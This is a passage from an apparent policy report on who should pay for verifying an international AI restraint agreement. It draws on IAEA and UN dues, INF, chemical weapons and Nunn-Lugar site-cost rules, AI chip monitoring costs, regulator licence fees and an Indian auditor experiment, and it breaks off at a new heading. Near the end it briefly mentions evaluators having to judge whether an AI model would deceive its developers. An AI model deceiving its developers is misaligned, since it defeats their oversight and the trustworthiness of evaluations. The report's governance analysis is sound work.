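The thirty benefit from inspections in A and B, since a catastrophe there would harm them too. But they would probably still ask why they should pay most of the cost of watching two richer countries, much as developing countries once asked about nuclear safeguards. A say over the budget might persuade them, but A and B would be reluctant to let thirty countries with little compute outvote them on inspections of their own data centres.

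A compute scale divides the cost according to where the work is done, because most of the inspectors would be in A. It also charges countries for every chip they declare, but no government would hide chips for the small saving this offers. If the members declared 10 million chips altogether, the verification body would cost $50 a year for each. If A hid a tenth of its 6 million chips, its share would fall from 60% to 57.4% and it would save about $12.8 million a year, or $21 for each hidden chip. At the projected $100,000 per chip, the hidden hardware would be worth $60 billion.

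Members therefore seem to have little reason to under-declare their chips at this budget. Even if they also divided the $2 billion for compute access by the same scale, the charge would be only $250 a chip. Disputes over which chips count are a more likely problem. A country might claim that old chips, chips under repair or chips that foreign companies rent should be excluded, and a government caught with undeclared chips could call it a billing dispute. The joint body could reduce these arguments by calculating shares from manufacturers' sales records, or by averaging several years as the UN does. It could also use separate definitions for billing and inspection, so that a chip excluded from a country's bill would still be subject to inspection.

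Under a compute scale, A would pay 60% of the budget and might demand 60% of the votes. Curl would separate votes from payments, as the physics laboratory CERN does by giving each member one vote regardless of its contribution. Large payers do not always accept this. In 1985 the US Congress voted to hold back part of the American contribution to the UN unless members' votes on the budget reflected what they paid. The other members refused weighted votes, but in 1986 they agreed to seek consensus on budgets, which gives every large payer something close to a veto.

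An equal split removes most of these arguments. Neither leader can claim to own the body, nobody saves money by hiding chips, and the thirty have no financial reason to stay out. B may object to paying as much as A for inspections of a third as much compute, but it may value formal equality enough to pay for it. The thirty would have no budgetary influence over a body that inspects them, and might reasonably doubt whether it would investigate A and B as firmly as it investigated everyone else.

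### When members do not pay

The IAEA ran short of money in 2026 despite a compulsory scale of contributions and nearly universal membership. In June the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said it could cover its operations only until mid-August, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). In a separate statement, the EU put unpaid contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for 2025, and called the increase unprecedented.

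Carlson and Tilemann (2026), in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, blame the IAEA's cash shortage on late payment by the United States and China, which together owe about $250 million a year. They describe the delays as bullying that could influence the agency's priorities. The delays leave inspectors short of cash whatever the reason, but the column does not show what either government intended, and some of the American delay comes from how the United States budgets for its dues. Bills like the IAEA's fall due in January, but since the 1980s the United States has paid many of them from the budget for the fiscal year that begins the following October.

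The penalty is weak. An IAEA member loses its vote only when it owes more than two years' contributions. Carlson and Tilemann think this has been enough to prevent prolonged default, but a government can pay very late and remain safely inside the limit. The UN has a similar rule in Article 19 of its Charter, under which a member loses its vote in the General Assembly if its arrears equal or exceed its contributions for the preceding two full years. A country that pays 22% can therefore owe almost 44% of an annual budget and still vote. Applied to the example pact, the rule has these results:

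| Scale | Share of the budget lost if A stops paying | What A can owe before it loses its vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to pay | 22% | Just under $220 million |
| Declared compute | 60% | Just under $600 million |
| Equal split between A and B | 50% | Just under $500 million |

On the compute scale, A could owe more than the body's entire annual budget and still keep its vote. Under an arrangement like MIRI's, taking the vote away would be worse, because if one of two members lost its vote, the other would run the agreement alone, and no superpower would stay in on those terms.

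Small countries are more likely to lose their votes, although their debts hardly affect the budget. Ten members had arrears above the Article 19 limit, according to the UN's *Letter dated 13 January 2025 from the Secretary-General* (2025). Members that cannot pay for reasons beyond their control can ask to keep their votes, and the UN's Committee on Contributions had recommended that Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe and Somalia keep theirs. Curl favours such flexibility. During the debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between funding its own research institutes and paying its CERN fees, and CERN suspended the fees instead of expelling it.

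Organisations can also withhold benefits. According to Curl, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) pauses technical assistance to members that do not pay. VCDNP's *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023) explains that the IAEA considers whether a country has paid its share of the technical cooperation fund when it allocates projects from that fund. These penalties work only on members that receive benefits. The example pact could suspend compute access for one of the thirty, but it gives A no benefit to withhold.

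Some governments deliberately withhold money for particular activities. In 2001 the Bush administration, which opposed the test ban treaty, stopped paying the part of the American contribution that funded preparations for on-site inspections, though it kept supporting the CTBTO's sensors. A party to an AI agreement could likewise pay for the chip register but refuse to pay for surprise inspections. In its resolution on the current UN scale, the General Assembly urges members to pay "in full, on time and without imposing conditions", which suggests that some do not.

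A reserve gives a body time to collect what it is owed, but the UN's is small. Its Working Capital Fund for 2025 was $250 million, enough for about 24 days of the regular budget. Members advance this money on the same scale as their dues, and the UN asked China for $50 million. To cover a full year without A's payments, the example pact would need a reserve of $110 million, $300 million or $250 million, depending on the scale. The members would have to fill it at the start, while relations were good.

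The UN's own rules also made its cash shortage worse. At the end of a budget period, it had to credit unspent money to members, even if the money was unspent because members had not paid it. Suppose a body has a budget of 100 but receives only 80, so it freezes hiring and spends 75. Its accounts show 25 unspent, so it owes its members 25, although it holds only 5. Onmanorama (2026) reported in July that the UN had scrapped this rule. The shortage can no longer grow this way, but late payers still owe what they owed before. A new body could avoid the problem by returning only cash it has received.

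Members can also underfund an organisation without missing a payment, by refusing to let its budget grow. Carlson and Tilemann trace the IAEA's long period without real growth to the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors, which later pressed UN bodies to accept no increase at all. With inflation at 3%, a frozen budget loses about a quarter of its value in ten years. The number of AI chips could multiply over the same period, so a verification body would do better with a budget that rises automatically with the amount of compute it has to inspect.

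### Voluntary money and fees for review

When the regular budget falls short, organisations ask for donations. The IAEA did this to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The agency estimated that the deal would add €9.2 million a year to its costs, and at first it paid for all of this from voluntary contributions. In August 2015 its director general, Yukiya Amano, warned that the money for interim monitoring, which cost about €800,000 a month, would run out by the end of September. Donors responded, and members later moved part of the cost into the regular budget, but roughly €4 million a year still had to come from voluntary contributions.

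Donors kept the monitoring funded in this case, and it shrank in 2021 because Iran restricted the inspectors' access. But the amounts were small, and several rich governments strongly wanted the deal to work. Dependence on donors is riskier when an important one turns against the agreement, as the United States did in 2018. An AI verification body would need more than fifty times as much money and would regularly have to report findings that embarrassed its richest members.

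Donors also influence what an organisation does. More than three quarters of the World Health Organization's budget is voluntary, and Curl cites observers who thought the organisation was slow to declare COVID-19 an emergency because it feared losing Chinese contributions. He argues that an AI organisation should be able to carry out its core functions even if every donor left. For gifts beyond that core funding, he endorses rules proposed by the law professor Kristina Daugirdas: a minimum number of donors for each project, a limit on the share one donor may provide, and a list of acceptable conditions. Such rules would allow a general gift for monitoring equipment, but not one that paid only for inspections in one particular state.

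The IAEA pays for routine inspections from its regular budget, though its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* says that improvements to methods and equipment increasingly depend on donations. That may be tolerable for nuclear material, but without donations for new methods, an AI inspectorate would struggle to do its job within a few years, because the chips and training techniques it had to check would have changed.

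Climate negotiators are having a similar argument about who should pay for technical review. Under Article 6.2 of the Paris Agreement, countries can trade emission reductions. The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) keeps the records, and teams of experts review what each country reports. In 2022 and 2023 this work had an approved budget of €7.6 million but only €0.7 million to spend. In the following two years the approved budget was €8.1 million, and €1.9 million was available. Of the money available over the four years, €1.0 million was left over from older carbon projects rather than new donations. Because of the shortfall, the secretariat could not finish building the system.

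The parties asked for options to discuss in Bonn in June 2026. The UNFCCC's *Options for funding the activities related to the infrastructure and processes* (2026) compares four:

| Source of money | Do the users pay? | Stability | Administrative burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core budget, which all parties fund | No | High | Low |
| Voluntary contributions | No | Low | Low |
| Charges for each use | Yes | Low | High |
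| Fixed fees for participating countries | Yes | High | Medium |

Most of the system's costs stay the same however much countries trade, and the secretariat learns how much they traded only afterwards. Charges for each use therefore suit it poorly, even though they sound fair. Fixed fees are steadier, but they have to be divided among the parties, and the method greatly changes what each one pays. If the 177 parties split the €7.2 million operating cost for 2026 and 2027 equally, each would pay €40,814. Under a UN-style scale, China would pay €1,589,296 and Burundi €72. China would be at the scale's 22% ceiling because the United States is not a party.

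Fees work less well for a restraint agreement. A country that trades emission reductions wants the review, because its trades depend on it, and the UNFCCC can suspend a participant that doesn't pay. But a country hiding a training run would be glad to lose its inspectors, so inspections would have to continue even in countries that were behind with their payments. Charging for each inspection would also give honest governments a reason to ask for fewer. Curl suggests that an AI organisation could earn about $10 million a year by charging companies for audits. That is 2% of the example pact's budget, so assessed contributions would still have to supply nearly all of it.

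## Who pays for inspection and dismantling at the site

A joint body's budget pays for its inspectors, but their work also costs money at the places they visit. Someone has to house them, install their equipment, stop work while they look around and, under some agreements, destroy whatever the agreement bans. Earlier arms control agreements dealt with these site costs in four ways:

- In nuclear inspections, the IAEA and the inspected country each bear their own expenses.
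- Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors divided the bill with their hosts item by item.
- Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country that has chemical weapons pays to destroy them and to have inspectors check the destruction.
- Under the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, the United States paid to dismantle former Soviet weapons because the countries that held them could not afford to.

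### Each side bears its own expenses

*The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972) sets the terms on which countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons accept inspections. Each country pays to keep records of its nuclear material and to admit inspectors. The IAEA pays its inspectors and pays for any extra measurements or samples they request. It also reimburses countries and companies for "extraordinary expenses" caused by a specific request from the agency, if it agreed to do so in advance. A country that is not an IAEA member must repay the agency's inspection expenses in full.

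The United States voluntarily opens some civilian nuclear plants to IAEA inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses these plants, and its *§ 75.46 Expenses* explains how their operators recover their expenses. Suppose an inspector at a fuel plant wants an extra uranium sample, which costs $5,000, and also wants the operator to halt a production line for a day, which costs $200,000. The IAEA pays for the sample. The halt is an extraordinary expense, so the NRC tells the operator whether the IAEA has agreed to cover it. An operator that halts the line without such an agreement may have to pay the $200,000 itself.

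This rule needs little paperwork, because most expenses stay with whoever incurs them. But it leaves plant operators with much of the routine cost, which does not appear in any international budget. It also gives the agency a reason to avoid requests it would have to pay for, especially when it is as short of cash as the IAEA was in 2026.

### Inspector and host divide the bill

The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), sets out who paid for what on a short visit. An American team of up to ten flew to Moscow or Irkutsk in its own aircraft and, at least four hours after its scheduled arrival, named the site it wanted to see. Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get the team there. The team had 24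 hours to inspect, or up to 32 if the escorts agreed. The Soviet Union paid for meals, lodging, local transport and medical care, while the United States paid for the aircraft and its fuel. Soviet teams visited American sites on the same terms, which balanced out much of the expense.

Each country could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. From June 1988, Soviet inspectors lived in Utah and monitored the Hercules plant, which made the Pershing II missile (Lifflander 2012, *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*). They checked every departing vehicle that was long enough to hold a banned missile. American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviet Union had made the SS-20.

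The inspecting side paid for nearly everything at these gates, including its inspectors' food and lodging. At Votkinsk, the Americans bought their own scanner, and the Soviet side charged them for digging the trenches and supplying the concrete. The inspecting side also had to compensate the host if the two sides agreed to rebuild or demolish a structure that was in the way. At the $250,000 a year assumed earlier for each AI inspector, a team of 30 would cost $7.5 million a year today, before equipment.

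The United States paid for an X-ray scanner at the Votkinsk missile plant, but this did not guarantee that the Americans could use it. They installed it to see inside missile canisters, because the plant also assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a stage that looked like part of the banned SS-20. In March 1990, during an argument over how to operate the scanner, Soviet officials shipped several missiles out without letting the Americans scan them. The two governments settled the dispute later that year.

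The START I treaty on long-range weapons also used permanent monitoring, but New START, which took effect in 2011, did not. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Governing dual-use technologies* that the expense and greater trust may explain the change. Russia had also come to dislike the arrangement, because American monitors stayed at Votkinsk for years after Russian monitors had left Utah.

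An inspector-pays rule discourages visits with little purpose, because the government requesting them has to pay, but it also favours rich governments. Under the INF Treaty, the two superpowers each monitored one factory gate, so their costs were fairly even. A small country couldn't have afforded to keep 30 people abroad for 13 years, even if it had good reasons for suspicion.

### The possessor pays

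The chemical weapons rule is the harshest of the four. Under the OPCW's *Article IV Chemical Weapons*, each country must pay to destroy its own stockpile. It must also pay for inspectors to verify storage and destruction, unless the OPCW Executive Council decides otherwise. Article V applies a similar rule to factories that made the weapons.

A country with a chemical weapons stockpile pays for both its destruction and the inspections. The country sends the OPCW a detailed plan at least 60 days before each year's destruction begins. Inspectors watch the work and monitor it with instruments on site, and the OPCW then invoices the country for their pay and travel. For inspections of ordinary chemical companies, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part II General Rules of Verification* shows that the host country arranges inspectors' lodging, meals and transport, and the OPCW reimburses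 it, so these inspections cost the host fairly little.

In the mid-1980s the US Army expected to destroy most of the American chemical weapons stockpile for about $2 billion, but by the time the programme finished in 2023 it had cost roughly $40 billion. Much of the increase came from safety requirements and local opposition to burning the weapons. A government that expects to pay for destruction has a good reason not to build a stockpile, but the rule that owners pay came too late to influence the United States and the Soviet Union, which had built theirs decades earlier.

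Russia inherited the largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons, about 40,000 tonnes, while its economy was collapsing. Cost was one of the main objections when its parliament considered the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it ratified in 1997 expecting foreign help. The government then budgeted far less than the work needed. Russia was supposed to destroy the first 1% of the stockpile by 2000 but didn't do so until 2003. It missed the main deadline of 2007 and the extended one of 2012, and finished in 2017. Other governments paid for part of the work. The United States gave more than $1 billion, mostly for a destruction plant at Shchuchye that opened in 2009. Congress had held up money for the plant for about two years, partly because members thought Russia was contributing too little.

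Billing possessors for verification also caused trouble at the OPCW. Negotiators had expected the United States and Russia to inspect each other under a separate 1990 agreement. The OPCW would then have done only complementary checks, with all members sharing the cost on the UN scale. The 1990 agreement never took effect, so the OPCW had to do the inspections itself and bill the two countries. Late payments contributed to a cash crisis in 2001, and the OPCW cut back its inspections. Members of an AI agreement who relied on A and B to inspect each other could face the same problem if those inspections stopped.

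The convention's members have not insisted on the rule when a country could not pay. Albania discovered 16 tonnes of chemical agent from its communist period, and the United States spent about $48 million to destroy it. When Syria joined in 2013, during its civil war, other governments paid to remove and destroy about 1,300 tonnes. The members cared more about getting rid of the weapons than about making the right country pay. A poor country might reasonably conclude that it can join first and negotiate payment later, though it might also stay out if it is unsure of getting help.

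### Weapons left in another country

The possessor-pays rule would have been unfair to China, where Japanese forces left large numbers of chemical weapons at the end of the Second World War. The convention therefore makes an exception for chemical weapons abandoned abroad since 1925 without the host country's consent. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part IV (B) Old Chemical Weapons and Abandoned Chemical Weapons*, the country that left them must supply all the money, experts and facilities needed to destroy them. The host only has to provide "appropriate cooperation".

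When Chinese builders dig up suspicious shells, China reports them to the OPCW, whose inspectors can verify where they came from. Japan sends specialists to identify and pack the shells, then pays to store and destroy them. It has built destruction plants in China, including one at Haerbaling, in the north-east, where the most shells are buried. The total cost so far is in the hundreds of billions of yen, or billions of dollars.

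Japan accepted the job before either country knew how large it was. In 1992 China estimated that there were over two million weapons, while later Japanese estimates were between 300,000 and 400,000. The work has missed deadlines in 2007, 2012 and 2022, and the current plan is to finish at Haerbaling in 2027. In 2008 prosecutors charged executives of Pacific Consultants International, a Japanese company that managed part of the project, with overcharging Japan's government by more than ¥100 million.

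Japan's obligation to destroy the weapons didn't settle who should pay for the harm they caused. In August 2003, mustard gas from buried drums killed one person and injured more than 40 in the Chinese city of Qiqihar. Japan paid ¥300 million but called it a cost of disposing of the weapons, not compensation to the victims. That wording helped Japan avoid accepting liability for other injuries.

A similar rule could apply to data centres that companies from A build in the smaller members of the example pact. If a company goes bankrupt and leaves behind 20,000 unregistered chips, the host may have neither the money nor the expertise to secure them, and A would have to pay for the work. The case would be simpler than Japan's because manufacturers' records would show who bought the chips. But A might argue that it isn't responsible for a private company's debts, so the pact would need to settle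 this in advance.

### A rival pays

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its nuclear weapons were in four new countries that had little money to guard or dismantle them. The US Congress responded by creating what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, often called Nunn-Lugar after the two senators who proposed it. It began with up to $400 million from the existing defence budget and for many years received roughly that amount annually. Over two decades it helped to deactivate more than 7,600 warheads and destroy about 900 intercontinental missiles. (Ukraine also received compensation for the warheads it gave up, which was a separate arrangement.)

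The United States mostly paid contractors and supplied equipment instead of giving Russia cash. Critics still worried that Russia could spend the money it saved on new weapons. Congress required the president to certify, among other things, that a recipient was investing substantially in dismantling its own weapons. Such conditions reassured American taxpayers but could stop work that made Americans safer.

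A fuel disposal project at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, shows how this kind of payment can fail. Russia asked for help disposing of about 30,000 tonnes of toxic fuel from missiles it was dismantling. Russia and the United States agreed on a plant that would turn the fuel into industrial chemicals, and the United States hired contractors and spent about $95 million on it. In 2002, when the plant was almost ready, Russian officials disclosed that their space programme had already used the fuel in rocket launches, leaving the plant with nothing to process. Russia had promised to supply the fuel, but the United States had not secured a binding commitment or a right to inspect the stocks.

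The United States spent about another $100 million on designs for a plant near Votkinsk to dispose of solid rocket motors. Local residents opposed the plant, Russia never secured the land, and the United States abandoned the project. In both cases the payer controlled the contractors but depended on the host for permits and accurate information. A payer can limit such losses by releasing money in stages, each tied to something it can check, such as a fuel inventory or a title to the land.

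Even with these failures, the programme was probably a bargain. In a typical year it cost little more than a thousandth of the US defence budget, and it removed weapons that had been aimed at American cities. But it depended on Russia's consent. In 2012 Russia, by then much richer, refused to renew the programme's underlying agreement on the old terms, and most of the remaining joint work ended within about two years.

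### Inspections that find nothing

A challenge inspection is a visit to a site that one country suspects and another may not have declared. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets any member request one anywhere in another member's territory. The OPCW notifies the host at least 12 hours before the team arrives. The Executive Council can stop a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. Neither country involved can take part in the decision.

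The requester does not normally pay. If the Council later finds abuse, it considers whether the requester should bear some of the cost. The nuclear test ban treaty is more specific about penalties. Its council could charge the requester for preparations and suspend its right to request another inspection. Neither treaty treats an inspection as abusive merely because it finds nothing.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Financial penalties are unlikely to be the main reason, since they apply only to members that abuse the right to request one. Governments may fear retaliation, exposure of their intelligence sources or the embarrassment of being wrong. They might therefore not request inspections even if requests were free, though charging for requests would discourage them further.

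Suppose inspectors have a 20% chance of finding a violation at each suspected AI site. Four out of five inspections requested in good faith would then find nothing. If the requester had to pay for each of those, it would usually lose money by acting on a reasonable suspicion. Charging only for abusive requests avoids this, but someone has to decide what counts as abuse. The MIRI draft's Executive Council has only two members, so if one complained about the other, no disinterested member could judge the complaint. The two countries would need an outside panel or have to accept some unnecessary inspections.

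### Applying the rules to a data centre

At the estimates given earlier, network taps between the 100,000 chips in a $10 billion data centre would cost $20–150 million. The inspected country could pay, as with chemical weapons, but it should not choose or own the devices that monitor it. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, the OPCW selects, calibrates and keeps custody of its inspectors' equipment, while the host may examine it on arrival. An AI verification body could likewise order the taps, let both sides test them and bill whichever country the pact named.

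The design of the equipment could matter more than the payment rule. Baker and colleagues say that some network taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, whereas checks built into the chips might require owners to replace insecure ones. If A, B and the thirty together had 10 million chips and had to replace a tenth of them at $30,000 each, the cost would be $30 billion, six times the pact's equipment budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. Relying on access shifts some of the cost from equipment, which the members buy once, to inspectors and interruptions, which they pay for every year.

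Halting chips for an inspection can be expensive. If the data centre's hardware lasts five years, the hardware loses about $5.5 million in value each day, or $2.28 per chip per hour, so halting every chip for two days would cost about $11 million, before counting any lost profit. Twenty inspectors working for ten days would cost about $200,000 at the salaries assumed earlier, and their aircraft and equipment perhaps another $300,000. A full challenge inspection would cost around $11.5 million, nearly all of it from downtime. If the team halted only 5% of the chips for the same period, the total would fall to about $1 million.

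Under the IAEA's rule, the operator would bear the cost of downtime unless the verification body had agreed in advance to reimburse it. That could lead to long arguments about reimbursement during an urgent inspection. The members could instead set a rate per chip-hour of downtime when they sign the pact, with no payment if inspectors find a violation. Honest operators would then have less reason to resist, and inspectors would have a reason to halt only the chips they needed to examine.

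If the requester paid the $11.5 million for each inspection, A could easily afford ten a year. The thirty smaller members would each pay an average of $3.3 million a year in dues on the compute scale, so a single inspection would cost one of them more than three years of dues. The joint body should probably pay for challenge inspections and require a deposit that the requester loses only if it abuses the process. A deposit of 5% of annual dues would be $15 million for A and about $167,000 for an average small member. That would make abuse costly for both without preventing the smaller member from requesting inspections.

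The MIRI draft requires even small clusters to be moved into monitored buildings if they have more than 16 H100s. Suppose a university has 64 of these chips, worth about $2 million, and moving them costs $100,000. If the university has to pay, it has a reason to hide the cluster or divide it into four groups of 16. One small cluster matters little, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that developers could link many sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each for a large training run, so even relatively small data centres may need monitoring.

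Moving 2,000 clusters at $100,000 each would cost $200 million, or 4% of the example pact's equipment budget. That seems a reasonable price for finding out where they are. The joint body could pay to move every cluster whose owner declares it within six months, and owners who declared later would pay their own moving costs. This should encourage early declarations, although some owners would still hide chips for other reasons.

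### Dividing the $5 billion

The example pact needs $5 billion of verification equipment. Its members could divide the bill by compute held, or A and B could split it equally:

| Rule | A pays | B pays | The thirty pay | Average for each of the thirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By compute held | $3 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | $33 million |
| Equally between A and B | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

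If equipment costs are proportional to the number of chips, dividing them among countries by compute means that each country pays for the equipment on its own territory. This is a possessor-pays rule. With 10 million chips in total, the charge is $500 per chip, or 0.5% of the projected $100,000 for a chip and the equipment around it, so the rule would hardly discourage anyone from building data centres. A possessor-pays rule is a stronger deterrent for chemical weapons because they can cost more to destroy than to make. The charge could still deter some of the thirty from joining, since an average member would owe $33 million at the start, ten times its annual dues on the same scale.

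Under the equal split, the thirty pay nothing for equipment and A saves $500 million. B pays $1.5 billion more than its own equipment costs. It might accept this to gain equal control over the choice of devices, or because it especially wants to see inside A's data centres. But if B is the reluctant party, A may need to pay B to join, whereas the equal split makes B cover part of A's equipment costs.

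The INF rule for factory gates would be even worse for B. If A and B each bought the equipment for the other's data centres and shared the cost of equipment for the thirty, A would pay $1.5 billion and B $3.5 billion. B would pay more because there is more to inspect in A. The rule suited the INF Treaty because each side monitored one factory gate. It would suit A and B only if they held similar amounts of compute.

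The equal split also becomes harder to defend as data centres grow. If A doubled its compute after joining, it would need another $3 billion of equipment, and B would pay half. The members could avoid this by sharing the cost of equipment at existing sites and requiring each country to pay for the equipment at any it builds later. Unlike the countries that built chemical weapons decades before the convention, each country would then know the cost of monitoring a new data centre before deciding to build it.

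## Charging AI companies without making inspectors dependent on them

Governments that owe money under a restraint agreement could raise it by charging AI companies a fee for each audit, an annual licence fee that covers a regulator's budget, or a levy on the chips the companies own. A company that pays may try to influence its inspectors, which will be much easier if it hires them itself than if someone else chooses them and sets their pay.

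### Audit fees and licence fees

Curl estimates that audit fees would raise about $10 million a year, assuming members pass laws requiring leading AI companies to have audits. His figure is based on a fee of about $200,000 for each of the roughly 45 companies that can afford to build their own large models, which comes to $9 million before rounding. He doesn't expect the fee to be a burden, because publicly traded companies already spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules in the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

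Audit fees could pay for the audits but not for much else. To raise the example pact's $500 million, the verification body would have to sell 2,500 audits a year at that price, or more than one a week to each company. Some international organisations earn a large part of their income from services. Curl notes that the International Organization for Standardization received nearly a third of its 2023 revenue from royalties on its standards, and that the ITU expected about a fifth of its 2024 budget to come from sources such as publication sales and filing fees. But both still need money from their members.

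A licence fee can raise far more. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, charges nuclear companies for nearly all of its budget. Congress sets the budget first, and the commission then works out what each company owes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives a budget of $971.5 million. Taxpayers cover $152.6 million of this, for work such as homeland security and for the fees of nonprofit universities, which are exempt. After a small billing adjustment, companies owe $818.8 million:

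- They pay $337 an hour for services to a particular company, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant. The commission expects to collect $188.2 million this way.
- They pay the other $630.6 million in annual fees, which depend on the type of licence. Operating reactors account for $527.6 million. Divided by 95 reactors, that is $5.554 million each, while a company licensed to use radioactive sources for industrial imaging pays $34,300.

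A reactor's owner has to pay the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) but can't choose its inspectors or negotiate their salaries. The owner also has a strong reason to pay on time, because the NRC can suspend its licence. The NRC expected only $4.5 million of its 2026 invoices to remain unpaid at the end of the year, about 0.5% of the fees it had to recover. At the IAEA, which has no comparable power over governments, unpaid contributions reached nearly a third of a year's dues.

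Companies can still ask politicians for lower charges. In 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to cap its fees for certain reviews, and somebody else has to pay for any hours above a cap. Developers of advanced reactors already pay a reduced rate of $154 an hour, and taxpayers cover the difference. The hourly rate also includes a share of overheads, so it depends on how many people the commission employs. In 2026 the rate rose by 6%, mainly because staff had left, leaving fewer working hours to cover those overheads.

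Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, to inspect the accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets. It gets most of its money from an annual support fee, which the listed companies and securities brokers pay instead of the accounting firms. According to Ho (2026), in *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*, the 2026 fee is $306.0 million. Listed companies pay $280.3 million of this, split according to their market value, and brokers pay $25.7 million.

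The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve the board's budget and fee. For 2026 the budget fell by 9.4% and the fee by 18.4%. King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) quotes the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, as saying that the fee "functions as a tax" on those who pay it. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) reports that the board must withhold $20.6 million this year under a law that limits federal spending, although the money comes from companies. Last year's withheld money becomes available at the same time. A compulsory fee can therefore protect inspectors from the companies they inspect but not from the government that approves their budget. If A's government had to approve an AI verification body's fee every year, it could weaken inspections by cutting the fee. The pact's members could make this harder by approving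 budgets jointly and for several years at a time.

### When the company chooses its auditor

The support fee pays for checks on accounting firms, but each listed company still chooses and pays the firm that audits its accounts. An auditor who reports too many problems may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of removing this incentive to be lenient. They ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

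Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting plants in Gujarat to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who was supposed to visit three times and measure its air and water pollution. An auditing firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about $800. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

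The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900 per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit. The researchers had raised the money for this fund, so the plants did not pay for these audits.
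3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The paper calls these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups. At the plants under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a common form of air pollution, were above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit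 readings falsely showed compliance.

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the terms of their work rather than from better auditors joining the scheme. Some auditors still cheated, as shown by the 39% of particulate readings in the reformed group that were just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

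Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the comparison plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The size of the effect is less certain than the improvement in reporting, because a few extremely dirty comparison plants increase the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of those plants, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

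Duflo and colleagues tested the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because reported pollution in the reformed group rose sharply when that pay began. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, auditors paid a higher flat fee could still take bribes if nobody repeated their readings. These back-checks would in turn achieve little if plants could still choose lenient auditors.

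An AI company that hires its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest as a plant in Gujarat that hired its own auditor. Gujarat's old system shows that compulsory audits, time limits and the threat of a ban may not be enough to overcome that conflict. A verification body could copy most of the reform by assigning evaluators to companies at random, paying them from a common fund and having a second team repeat a fifth of their tests.

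Accuracy would be harder to measure. In Gujarat, two people could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. An AI evaluator may have to judge whether a model would deceive its developers, and there is no agreed instrument for that. The model might also change before the second team could check the result, so companies would have to keep a copy of each model as tested, along with the evaluator's records. Even then, a bonus for matching the second team could encourage evaluators to stick to tests with predictable results.

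Random assignment also works better with many auditors. At least 34 auditing firms took part in each year of the trial, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate frontier AI models in depth. And honest reports would not have reduced pollution if the regulator had ignored them. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An AI company has less to fear from a bad report unless somebody can impose a comparable penalty.

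### Who selects and pays AI evaluators today

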